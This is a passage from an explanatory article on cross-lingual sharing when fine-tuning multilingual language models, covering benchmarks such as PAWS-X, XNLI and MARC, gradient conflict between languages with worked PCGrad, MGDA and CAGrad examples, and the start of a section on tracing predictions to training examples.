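# Cross-lingual sharing during the fine-tuning of multilingual language models

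## Multilingual models, fine-tuning and the benchmarks

A multilingual language model is a neural network that processes text in many languages with one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the languages share these parameters, training the model on French examples also changes how it handles German or Hindi ones. Cross-lingual sharing means that a model uses in one language what it learned from data in another. Sharing is of practical interest because most labelled examples are in English, while international products need systems that work in dozens of languages, and annotating data in all of them is unrealistic, as Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *XNLI*. Sharing might make up for the missing data, but it might also do harm, because a change that improves results in one language can worsen them in another.

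### One network for many languages

The models are transformers, which cut text into word pieces (whole words or fragments) and look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece. The vectors then pass through a stack of twelve or more layers. In each layer, several attention heads compute a new vector for every piece as a weighted average over the whole text, with weights that depend on how well the pieces match. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector for a word reflects its context.

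Nothing in this design is specific to a language. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced Facebook AI's XLM-R, which uses one vocabulary of 250,000 word pieces and one set of weights for 100 languages. Its predecessor, multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google released in 2018, covers 104 languages with about 120,000 pieces. Some pieces are shared between languages. For example, "DNA" is a single entry in mBERT's vocabulary and appears in both English and Chinese text. Neither model receives a marker for the language of the input.

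In pretraining, the first of two training stages, developers run enormous amounts of raw text through the network. For mBERT and XLM-R, they hid some of the word pieces and adjusted the parameters until the network predicted the hidden pieces well from the words on both sides. The text was Wikipedia for mBERT and 2.5 terabytes of web pages for XLM-R. The developers did not match sentences with their translations, and no part of the training objective rewarded similar vectors for sentences with the same meaning.

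Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples for a task or behaviour. To make a classifier, a researcher adds a small new network, the classification head, on top of the pretrained one. For each labelled example, the head turns the final vector of a special first token into one score per label. The training procedure compares these scores with the correct label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, usually in the whole model as well as the head. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) describes three or four passes over the data with small updates as typical. Joint multilingual fine-tuning uses examples from several languages at once.

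mBERT and XLM-R are encoders: they turn a text into vectors, drawing on the context to the left and right of each word, and they need a head to turn those vectors into an answer. A generative model, such as GPT or Claude, predicts the next word piece from the preceding ones and so can write its answer out. Much of the closest work on sharing during fine-tuning uses encoders, and fairly small ones. The version of XLM-R on which Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) traced predictions back to training examples, in *How do languages influence each other?*, has 270 million parameters. That limits what such work can establish about the generative models that most people now use.

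### The early evidence of transfer

Nobody had designed mBERT to carry a skill from one language to another. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, tested whether it did so anyway. They fine-tuned the model on labelled data in one language and tested it in a language that was absent from the fine-tuning data. This is zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. (The word "zero-shot" also describes asking a generative model to do a task without worked examples, which is a different matter.)

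One of their tasks was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. After fine-tuning on Urdu alone, mBERT tagged 91% of Hindi words correctly. The two languages are close relatives, but Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari, so the fine-tuning data contained no labelled words in Devanagari. After fine-tuning on English, the model tagged 87% of words correctly in Bulgarian but only 49% in Japanese. Pires and colleagues suspected that word order explained the difference, since English and Bulgarian put the verb before its object and Japanese puts it after.

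Wu and Dredze extended the test to five tasks and 39 languages. On a three-way inference task where guessing gives about 33%, mBERT fine-tuned in English scored 82.1% in English and 66.3% on average over 15 languages. Its lowest score was 50.4%, in Swahili. The skill therefore transferred to other languages, but with a large drop in accuracy.

The transfer may have depended on text that languages share, such as numbers, names and web addresses. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. They created Fake-English by shifting the code of every character in English text by a large constant. Fake-English keeps the grammar, word order and statistics of English but shares no word pieces with any other language. They pretrained two-language versions of BERT, fine-tuned them on the inference task in English or Fake-English, and tested them in the other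 language. Accuracy in Spanish was 72.3% with real English and 70.9% with Fake-English. In Hindi and Russian, accuracy fell by less than one point.

Word order mattered much more. When K and colleagues shuffled words within sentences during pretraining, Spanish accuracy fell from 70.9% to as low as 62.5%, and Hindi from 59.6% to 43.1%. When they kept only the target language's word frequencies, accuracy fell to roughly chance. Network depth also mattered.

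These were small models of two languages each, so the result might not hold elsewhere. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) similarly rewrote a language in a different script with the word order intact, and found zero-shot results about on par with supervised ones. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) still lists both Wu and Dredze's finding that languages with more shared word pieces transfer better and K and colleagues' finding that the overlap hardly matters. The two findings are compatible, because shared words can help transfer without being necessary for it, and languages that share words tend to have much else in common.

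### Transfer compared with what?

Positive transfer means that training on one language improves results in another. Negative interference means that it worsens them, often through gradient conflict, where a training step that lowers the error in one language raises it in the other. Both are comparative terms, and a good deal of confusion comes from leaving the baseline unstated. Write A(S, t) for a model's score in language t after fine-tuning on the languages in S, and A(∅, t) for its score with no fine-tuning at all. Then there are three comparisons to keep apart:

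- **Zero-shot against joint fine-tuning**, A({English}, t) against A({English, t, …}, t). This measures the value of having data in the test language. It says next to nothing about whether English helps, because the winning mixture contains t itself.
- **Joint against single-language fine-tuning**, A({English, t, …}, t) against A({t}, t). Here the data in t are present on both sides, so the difference comes from adding the other languages. A gain is positive transfer and a loss is negative interference.
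- **Fine-tuned against untouched model**, A({English}, t) against A(∅, t). This measures what English fine-tuning did to t, starting from whatever pretraining had already put there.

Two experiments show how much the choice of baseline can affect the conclusion. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R to find names of people, places and organisations in English, Dutch, Spanish and German. In *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned mBERT to recognise paraphrases and averaged the results over six languages other than English.

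| Fine-tuning data | Finding names, XLM-R base (F1 score) | Paraphrase, mBERT (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| The test language only | 88.8 | 84.2 |
| All languages together | 87.7 | 87.2 |

Joint fine-tuning beat English-only fine-tuning by more than eight points on both tasks. In the name-finding task, however, all four languages, including English, did slightly worse with joint fine-tuning than with fine-tuning on their own data alone. The gap of about one point is weak evidence of mild negative interference. In the paraphrase task, joint fine-tuning beat single-language fine-tuning by three points. This looks like positive transfer, but whether it is depends on how the data was created, as discussed below.

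Scores in the zero-shot row can also depend on labelled examples in the test language. Researchers save a model at several points during fine-tuning and must choose one. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus*, used such examples to choose, because choosing by results in the source language made zero-shot scores vary a lot. Wu and Dredze chose by results in English only, so scores from the two procedures are not strictly comparable.

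A fine-tuned generative model needs to be compared with the same model before fine-tuning. An encoder hardly needs this comparison, since its new classification head starts from random values and can only guess. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. Without fine-tuning for the task, the models were right on 95% to 97% of 500 French and 500 Japanese reviews. (The reviews have been public since 2020, so the pretraining text may have included some of them.) If someone fine-tuned one of these models on English reviews and then measured 96% accuracy in French, the score would not be evidence of cross-lingual transfer, because the model was already about that accurate before fine-tuning.

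### The three benchmarks

PAWS-X, XNLI and the Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus, or MARC, supply the data for Choenni, Garrette and Shutova's tracing work.

The PAWS-X task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same. It is based on *PAWS*, an English dataset that Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built because existing classifiers misclassified pairs with the same words but different meanings. For example, swapping the two places in "flights from New York to Florida" keeps every word but reverses the direction of travel. They made such pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and human raters then judged the results. For PAWS-X, Yang and colleagues machine-translated 49,401 English training pairs into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Professional translators produced 23,659 pairs for testing and development. One English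 item pairs "However, in order to defeat Slovak, Derek must become a vampire attacker" with "However, in order to become Slovak, Derek must defeat a vampire assassin". The correct label is "not a paraphrase". As the example suggests, the sentences can be odd, and a classifier that only counts shared words will fail on them.

XNLI is an inference benchmark in which a classifier must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise "You don't have to stay there" entails the hypothesis "You can leave". Crowd workers wrote and checked 7,500 English pairs, and translators translated them into 14 more languages, including French, Swahili and Urdu, for 112,500 pairs in all. The training data are MultiNLI, an older English collection, and machine translations of it. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) extended the benchmark to Burmese.

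MARC consists of reviews that Amazon customers wrote in English, Japanese, German, French, Spanish and Chinese between 2015 and 2019. Each language has 200,000 reviews for training, 5,000 for development and 5,000 for testing, divided evenly among the five star ratings. The task is to predict the rating or, in a simpler version, whether the review is positive or negative. The example in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* is a one-star German review titled "Leider nicht zu empfehlen" (unfortunately not recommended), whose writer complains that the article faded after one wash. Amazon no longer hosts the corpus, but researchers still use copies of it, as in *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation* (2026).

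### Why translated data matter

Parallel datasets contain the same examples translated into several languages. PAWS-X and XNLI are parallel and MARC is not, and this difference affects almost any claim about sharing.

In a parallel training set, every German example has a Spanish counterpart with the same content and label. If the prediction for a Spanish test sentence depends mainly on German training examples, the content alone cannot explain why the German versions mattered more. Choenni and colleagues rely on this when they note that each language has an equal chance of appearing among the most influential examples. MARC is not parallel, and Keung and colleagues found that its mix of products differs substantially between languages, with Chinese reviews heavily skewed towards books. A German training review might therefore influence the prediction for a Spanish review simply because both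 are about kettles.

Parallel data make the gains from joint fine-tuning hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one mBERT model on all their data, which included each pair in seven languages. Its three-point advantage over single-language fine-tuning might reflect something learned across languages, or the benefit of seeing each example in several wordings, which rewording the examples within one language could perhaps provide too. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues describe training on all the translated XNLI sets as "some form of cross-lingual data augmentation". Yang and colleagues ran no control with reworded examples in a single language, so their result is consistent with either explanation.

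Translation can also introduce inconsistencies. In one Chinese pair from PAWS-X, the translator kept the names "Four Rivers" and "Audubon" in Latin letters in one sentence and wrote them in Chinese characters in the other. Names left in Latin letters give the Chinese and English versions word pieces in common, and a method that measures the similarity of training examples may be affected by these. Translation can also make labels wrong, because XNLI's labels are copied from the English originals. The XNLI paper reports a Chinese item in which "upright", which followed from "standing", became "sitting upright", turning an entailment into a contradiction. Such cases seem rare, since two bilingual annotators who relabelled samples recovered the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones.

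The larger worry is that translated benchmarks miss cultural differences in how people express themselves, a limitation that Conneau, Lample and colleagues acknowledge in XNLI. Rajiv and colleagues found that an encoder others had fine-tuned on inference data, including XNLI, mistook 39 of 250 negative Japanese reviews for positive ones. By their informal reading, 97% of the 39 contained indirect criticism or positive framing, such as praise for the design before an account of how the product failed. An English complaint translated into Japanese would mostly keep its English bluntness. Translated benchmarks therefore make languages look more alike than they are in ordinary use, and researchers who measure sharing on PAWS-X and XNLI probably overestimate it somewhat.

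## How a gradient step in one language changes the loss in another

A short calculation estimates how much one training step on German examples changes a model's loss on Hindi ones. It explains why training on translations tends to help, and it defines precisely what it means for two languages to conflict. It also shows that a conflict need not hurt either language, so finding conflicts is not enough to show that joint training does harm.

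### The first-order rule

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are on some examples, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. For both classifiers and generative models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises if that parameter goes up slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, multiplies the gradient by a small number η (eta, the learning rate) and subtracts the result from the parameters.

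Let g_i be the gradient of the loss in language i, and g_j the gradient in language j. A step on language i alone moves the parameters by −ηg_i. If the move is small, the loss in language j changes by roughly the slope in each parameter times the distance moved in that parameter, added up over all parameters. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives their inner product, written g_i · g_j, so the change in language j's loss is

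ΔL_j ≈ −η (g_i · g_j)

The rule is "first-order" because it uses the slopes of the losses and ignores how they change during the step. A step on language i also lowers the loss in language j if the inner product of the two gradients is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer and interference between two training examples by this sign.

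The gradients of two languages conflict when their inner product, g_i · g_j, is negative. Researchers usually report the cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction). It has the same sign as the inner product but does not depend on the gradients' lengths.

The inner product is the same in either order, so at a given point in training, a step on English changes the Korean loss by as much as a step on Korean changes the English loss. If an experiment finds that English data help Korean far more than Korean data help English, the cause must be something the one-step rule does not capture, such as the amount of data or the length of training. A parameter contributes to the inner product only if both languages' losses have a nonzero slope there, so the potential for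 both transfer and interference grows with the number of shared parameters. TracIn, a method for tracing a prediction to training examples, sums the same inner product over checkpoints saved during training.

### Similar vectors, similar gradients

The classification head is the easiest place to see why gradients in two languages would agree at all. The head has one row of weights per label. It takes the inner product of each row with the text's vector h, and then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The gradient for a label's row is h multiplied by that label's error, which is the probability the model gave the label minus the correct value (1 for the right label and 0 for the others). For two examples a and b, the inner product of the head's gradients therefore splits into two factors:

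(errors of a · errors of b) × (h_a · h_b)

When an untrained XNLI head gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, an English pair labelled "entailment" and its French translation both have the errors (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the inner product of these errors is 2/3. If the model gives the two translations similar vectors, the other factor, the inner product of the vectors, is large and positive, and a step on the English example lowers the loss on the French one. If the vectors are perpendicular, the change to the head does not affect the French loss. For a French example with a similar vector but the label "contradiction", the different label makes the error factor −1/3, so the same step raises the loss.

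Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derived the same split for the output layer of generative models and added a term for all the layers below it. Under simplifying assumptions about how the learning signal travels back through the network, this term is also a product of two factors. The first measures how well the two errors agree after they pass back through the output layer. The second is the similarity of the two texts' internal vectors, summed over all layers, plus the number of word pieces the texts share. Under these assumptions, similar vectors mean similar gradients throughout the network.

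The lower layers matter more when a model has to write its answer than when it picks a label. An XNLI head has the same three labels in every language, but a generative model predicts different word pieces when it answers in Korean than when it answers in English, so the errors overlap little at the output. Ren and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. For each English question, they used the predicted influence to pick out its translations from a pool of candidates in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. With the output-layer term alone, the method succeeded for 44.5% of the mathematics questions and 48.8% of the general-knowledge questions. Adding the term for the lower layers raised these rates to 60.0% and 62.5%, while random choice succeeded for about 2%. The test shows that the model's gradients link translations, although finding a translation is easier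 than proving that training on it helps.

Similar vectors do not guarantee that gradients agree on every task. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared the gradient of an alignment objective, which rewards similar vectors for translations, with the gradients of ordinary tasks in XLM-R. The two mostly pointed in similar directions for sentence classification, but their cosine similarity was often near zero or negative for part-of-speech tagging. A plausible reason is that a tagger must label each word, and translations differ in the word forms and word order that tagging depends on.

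### A worked example in English and Korean

Suppose a model has two parameters and is trained with a learning rate of η = 0.01. The English gradient is (3, 1) and the Korean gradient is (−1, 2). Their inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so the gradients conflict, and their cosine similarity is about −0.14.

A step on English alone lowers the English loss (−0.01 × (9 + 1) = −0.10) and slightly raises the Korean loss (−0.01 × (−1) = +0.01).

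Joint fine-tuning instead uses the average of the two gradients, which is (1, 1.5). The English loss now changes by −0.01 × (3 + 1.5) = −0.045, and the Korean loss by −0.01 × (−1 + 3) = −0.02. Both losses fall, although the gradients conflict as much as before. The Korean half of the average lowers the Korean loss by more than the English half raises it. In general, an average step lowers the Korean loss as long as the inner product of the Korean gradient with itself (here 5) is larger than the size of its negative inner product with the English gradient (here 1).

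That condition can fail if one gradient is much longer than the other. If the English gradient is ten times as long, at (30, 10), the cosine is still −0.14, but the inner product with the Korean gradient is now −10, which is larger in magnitude than the Korean gradient's squared length of 5. The average gradient is (14.5, 6), and the Korean loss changes by −0.01 × (−14.5 + 12) = +0.025. Joint training raises the Korean loss once the English gradient is more than five times its original length.

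Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, made the same point when they wrote that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They expected damage where three conditions coincide: the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss has high curvature, which means that its slopes change quickly as the parameters move. Their remedy, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

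g_i′ = g_i − [(g_i · g_j) / (g_j · g_j)] g_j

For the scaled English gradient this gives (30, 10) − (−10/5) × (−1, 2) = (28, 14), and the Korean gradient becomes (−0.7, 2.1). Each is perpendicular to the other language's original gradient. The average of the two adjusted gradients is (13.65, 8.05). A step along it lowers the Korean loss by 0.0245 instead of raising it by 0.025, and lowers the English loss by 4.90 instead of 4.95. If two gradients do not conflict, PCGrad does not change them.

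By the first-order rule, the summed loss falls by 4.9245 with PCGrad and by 4.925 with the plain average, so PCGrad is no better overall and only divides the progress differently between the languages. Any advantage in total loss must come from effects the rule ignores. Yu and colleagues proved that one PCGrad update ends at a total loss at least as low as a plain update's if the curvature is high, the learning rate is large enough, and the conflict is strong relative to the difference in size. The last condition requires the cosine to be no higher than the negative of a score for how similar the gradients are in length, which is 1 when the lengths are equal. In the original example the score is 0.94, so the cosine would have to be −0.94 or lower, but it is −0.14. With the scaled English gradient, the score drops to 0.14 and the condition just holds.

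### Pareto optimality, MGDA and CAGrad

A model is Pareto optimal if no change to its parameters could improve one language without making another worse. There are usually many such models, some better in English and some better in Korean, and together they form a trade-off curve. Checking for Pareto optimality directly is impractical, so researchers use a weaker condition. A model is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the languages' gradients, with nonnegative weights, is zero. With two languages and nonzero gradients, this means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

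The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of the languages' gradients and steps along it. Unless that average is zero, a small step lowers every language's loss. In the scaled example, MGDA gives English a weight of only 1.5%, and the Korean and English losses both fall by 0.048. The English loss fell about a hundred times as much with the plain average.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) objected in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* that MGDA and PCGrad can settle at any point on the trade-off curve, depending on where training starts. Their alternative, CAGrad, considers only updates whose distance from the average gradient is at most a fraction c of that gradient's length, and picks the one that most improves whichever language improves least. If c is below 1, CAGrad converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss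 is zero, as plain gradient descent does.

| Gradients | Update | Direction | English loss | Korean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (3, 1), Korean (−1, 2) | English only | (3, 1) | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| | Average | (1, 1.5) | −0.045 | −0.02 |
| English (30, 10), Korean (−1, 2) | Average | (14.5, 6) | −4.95 | +0.025 |
| | PCGrad | (13.65, 8.05) | −4.90 | −0.0245 |
| | MGDA | (−0.55, 2.12) | −0.048 | −0.048 |
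| | CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (10.99, 13.02) | −4.60 | −0.15 |

### How often languages conflict

Measurements of the similarity between languages' gradients disagree, partly because they come from different stages of training. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) compared gradients during pretraining. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic, and seldom saw a cosine similarity below −0.1. The similarity started high and declined, and was greater for related languages such as English and German. PCGrad did about as well as mixing the languages in every batch, as one would expect when there is little conflict to remove.

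However, a cosine computed over the whole model can hide conflicts in parts of it. The inner product for the whole model is the sum of the inner products for its parts, so a conflict of −2 in one layer cancels an agreement of +2 in another. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) describes this pattern in reinforcement learning across subject areas such as mathematics and question answering. The gradients for the whole model were close to perpendicular, but those for individual attention and feed-forward modules consistently conflicted or consistently agreed.

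Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, measured gradient conflict between languages while fine-tuning generative models on eight languages. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, the average cosine between the languages' gradients varied widely throughout training and was often negative. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which is much better at languages other than English, the average stayed largely positive, with occasional sharp conflicts. The conflicts were concentrated in the early and late layers. Other researchers have found that these layers do more language-specific processing, while the middle layers are more universal.

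Hoang and colleagues counted a training step as a conflict in a given layer if the gradients of at least one pair of languages had a negative cosine. Eight languages make 28 pairs, so if each pair conflicted independently in just 5% of steps, 76% of steps would count as conflicts. A batch of 128 examples also leaves only about 16 per language, and sampling noise alone can make weakly agreeing gradients appear to conflict. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence in vision models that conflicting gradient directions are a problem specific to multi-task training. Differences in gradient size set multi-task training apart. For languages, a natural check would be to count how often two batches of English conflict.

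### A test on eight languages

Hoang and colleagues then tested whether removing the conflicts improves the result. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate 1,000 conversations and 630 worked reasoning problems from English into Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. With the English originals, this made 13,040 training examples, and each model went through them three times. The models were the pretrained versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, without any instruction training.

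The two baselines were ordinary fine-tuning, which draws batches without controlling the mix of languages, and a balanced loader, which gives each language an equal share of every step and averages the gradients with equal weights. The other three methods, MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad, were applied separately to "buckets" of up to 500 million parameters. Training software already moves gradients between processors in such buckets, so working in buckets avoids holding a whole extra gradient in memory. This lengthened the training of Llama-3-8B from 0.6 hours to between 0.7 and 0.8 hours.

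The current version of the paper proves that the stopping condition for this bucket-by-bucket method is looser than ordinary Pareto stationarity, because each bucket may weight the languages differently. An earlier version described the condition as stricter. The bucket method was not clearly better than the same algorithms applied to the whole gradient. On Qwen3-4B the two differed by less than a point, and whole-model PCGrad was ahead on languages absent from the fine-tuning data (70.8 against 70.0). The bucket method's practical advantage is that it uses less memory.

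The scores below are averages over four benchmarks covering reading comprehension, science questions, mathematics and general knowledge. "Seen" means the eight fine-tuning languages, and "unseen" means German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese.

| Model and languages | Untouched | Ordinary | Balanced loader | MGDA | CAGrad | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, seen | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
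| Llama-3.1-8B, seen | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, seen | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, seen | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, unseen | 44.3 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unseen | 50.1 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, unseen | 71.2 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, unseen | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.3 |

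All three methods beat ordinary fine-tuning for every model, by 1.6 to 2.9 points on the seen languages. Part of that gain is unrelated to conflict, since the balanced loader alone recovered about half of it on the two Llama models. Compared with the balanced loader, the methods' advantage is 0.8 to 1.8 points on seen languages and 0.9 to 2.7 on unseen ones. This advantage is modest, but it appears in all 24 comparisons of averages, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of it.

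Ordinary fine-tuning made both Qwen models worse than before, on both seen and unseen languages. The conflict-aware methods brought them back to about where they started, though Qwen3-4B remained slightly worse on unseen languages. Judged by these benchmarks, Qwen3-4B was better in Spanish and French without any fine-tuning.

Most of the damage was to reading comprehension, which Hoang and colleagues measured with Belebele, a benchmark that has the same passages and questions in every language:

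| Model | Seen: untouched | Seen: ordinary | Seen: three methods | Unseen: untouched | Unseen: ordinary | Unseen: three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.8 | 53.5 | 56.4–56.8 | 55.9 | 60.7 | 62.4–63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 53.1 | 57.0–57.2 | 67.8 | 61.3 | 63.2–65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 69.8 | 72.6–73.0 | 83.8 | 76.0 | 79.4–79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 75.3 | 77.9–78.4 | 85.0 | 80.6 | 83.6–83.9 |

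The Qwen models lost around six points on the seen languages and between four and eight on the unseen ones, and Llama-3.1 lost about as much. In most cases, the three methods recovered roughly half of the loss or more. It is doubtful that this loss comes from languages interfering with each other. The fine-tuning data were conversations and reasoning problems, so the model may have lost some of its reading ability while learning a different kind of task, and the same might have happened with English data alone. Fine-tuning on a single language would distinguish the two explanations.

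### What the gains prove about conflict

PCGrad gives the most direct evidence that conflict matters, because it changes the update only when two gradients conflict. If the batches are balanced in both cases, its improvement over the balanced loader can only come from the steps and buckets where it removed a conflict. The improvement may not come from sparing a language from harm, though, because projection also changes how much each language counts in the update, and that alone could help.

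The results for individual languages do not fit well with the idea that conflict-aware methods protect the languages that would otherwise lose out. Swahili, which had the lowest score of the eight languages in all four models before fine-tuning, did worse with these methods than with the balanced loader in 7 of 12 comparisons. In Llama-3.1, its score fell from 30.9 to between 28.3 and 29.8. English, the strongest language in all four models, improved in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gains were in Indonesian, where CAGrad beat the balanced loader by 5.8 points on Llama-3, but the balanced loader had done 2.3 points worse there than ordinary fine-tuning.

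Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, suggesting that the specialised methods work partly by discouraging overfitting. They found that adding up the losses, together with standard techniques against overfitting, matched or beat those methods. Their explanation would fit the Qwen results, where the gain comes largely from the model keeping abilities it would otherwise have lost. A lower learning rate might also have preserved them, since Hoang and colleagues trained the Qwen models at a peak rate five times that of the Llama models.

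Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran the kind of comparison needed to settle this, on translation from English. They trained models on French and Chinese together in fixed proportions, from 10% to 90% French, and drew the trade-off curve. MGDA, PCGrad and three similar methods all landed on that curve, so the right fixed proportion would have matched any of them. They also found that trying only a few learning rates shifts scores six to seven times as much as changing the random seed, so a poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Hoang and colleagues compared their methods with only one fixed mixture.

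Selecting data by gradient provides separate evidence. *CONGRAD* (2025) describes training on preferences between better and worse answers in ten languages, with examples filtered by the similarity of their gradients. After the last round, a Llama model scored 72.6 when trained on the most similar examples and 64.1 when trained on the least similar. A Gemma model scored 64.7 and 57.0. Gradient agreement clearly predicts which examples are more useful for training here, but it may also pick out cleaner examples, since the gradient of a badly translated or wrongly labelled example will tend to disagree with the rest.

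### What the first-order rule leaves out

The rule holds for small steps. In the original example, it predicts that the average step lowers the Korean loss by 0.02. The next term in the approximation is half the squared length of the step times the curvature, and a curvature of about 123 would cancel the gain. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, a curvature of about 12 would cancel it. The step in the scaled example is far too large for the rule to hold, because the predicted fall of 4.95 in the English loss is more than four times the loss of an untrained three-way classifier, which is 1.1. The prediction indicates a steep slope, and a fall that large should not be expected in practice.

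Small effects can also add up over many steps. Ren and colleagues distinguish "collision", where a few updates with strong opposing errors abruptly damage an existing ability, from "erosion", where many weak conflicts gradually damage it. A cosine slightly below zero would look harmless at any single step but might still lead to erosion if it stayed negative for thousands of steps.

A more basic problem is that the inner product of the two gradients predicts the effect of a plain gradient step, but almost everyone fine-tunes with Adam or its variant AdamW. These adaptive optimisers divide a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its typical size. *LESS* (2024) corrects the rule by replacing the training gradient in the inner product with Adam's rescaled update, which can reverse the prediction. On Adam's first step, the division leaves only the signs of the gradient,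 so every parameter moves by η. An English gradient of (3, 1) therefore gives the direction (1, 1). With a Korean gradient of (−1, 2) and η = 0.01, the Korean loss changes by −0.01 × (−1 + 2) = −0.01, so a step on English alone helps Korean even though the gradients conflict.

Adam can also break the guarantees of the conflict-aware methods. In the scaled example, Adam's first step turns MGDA's direction (−0.55, 2.12) into (−1, 1), and the English loss rises by 0.20, although MGDA is designed to prevent any loss from rising. Adam turns PCGrad's direction into (1, 1), the same direction it would produce from the plain average. The effect is less extreme on later steps, because Adam's running averages then include earlier gradients. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover plain gradient steps, while their experiments used AdamW.

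The rule also leaves out capacity, which is how much a network of a given size can learn. It describes the slopes at one setting of the parameters, not whether another setting would serve both languages well. Xin and colleagues found that making the translation model up to four times as deep improved the whole trade-off curve for both French and Chinese. Their deepest model had 187 million parameters, compared with 120 million in the small model, and trained slightly faster than the small model did with MGDA, which is slow because it computes a separate gradient for each language. In that experiment, using the extra computing time to train a larger model worked better than using it to resolve conflicts in a small one.

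## Tracing a prediction to training examples: the method and its reliability

While the first-order rule covers a single training step, training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to one prediction over a whole training run. For example, if a model fine-tuned on five languages classifies a Spanish sentence correctly, attribution ranks all the training examples by their contribution, and a researcher can count how many of the top ones are in Spanish and how many are in other languages. The count is reliable only if the ranking is accurate, and the evidence on that is mixed.

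### Leaving one example out

A direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to train the model with and without it and compare the loss on the test sentence. Doing this for every example in a training set of 10,000 takes 10,001 training runs.

Measuring a training example's influence by leaving it out would be unreliable even with unlimited computing time. One example among many changes a model very little, and other variation can be much larger. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports such variation in an image classifier trained on 1.2 million pictures. After two more passes over the full training set, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. The effect of leaving out a single picture would be hard to detect against a change of that size.

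Near-copies are also a problem for leave-one-out. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that deleting one of several copies is likely to have no effect, even if the copies together matter a great deal. A parallel training set is full of near-copies. If the German version of a PAWS-X pair is deleted from a five-language set, its four translations remain. Leave-one-out could therefore give all five versions low scores and make it look as if no language mattered.

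### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical method from 1980 that estimates the effect of leaving an example out without any retraining:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

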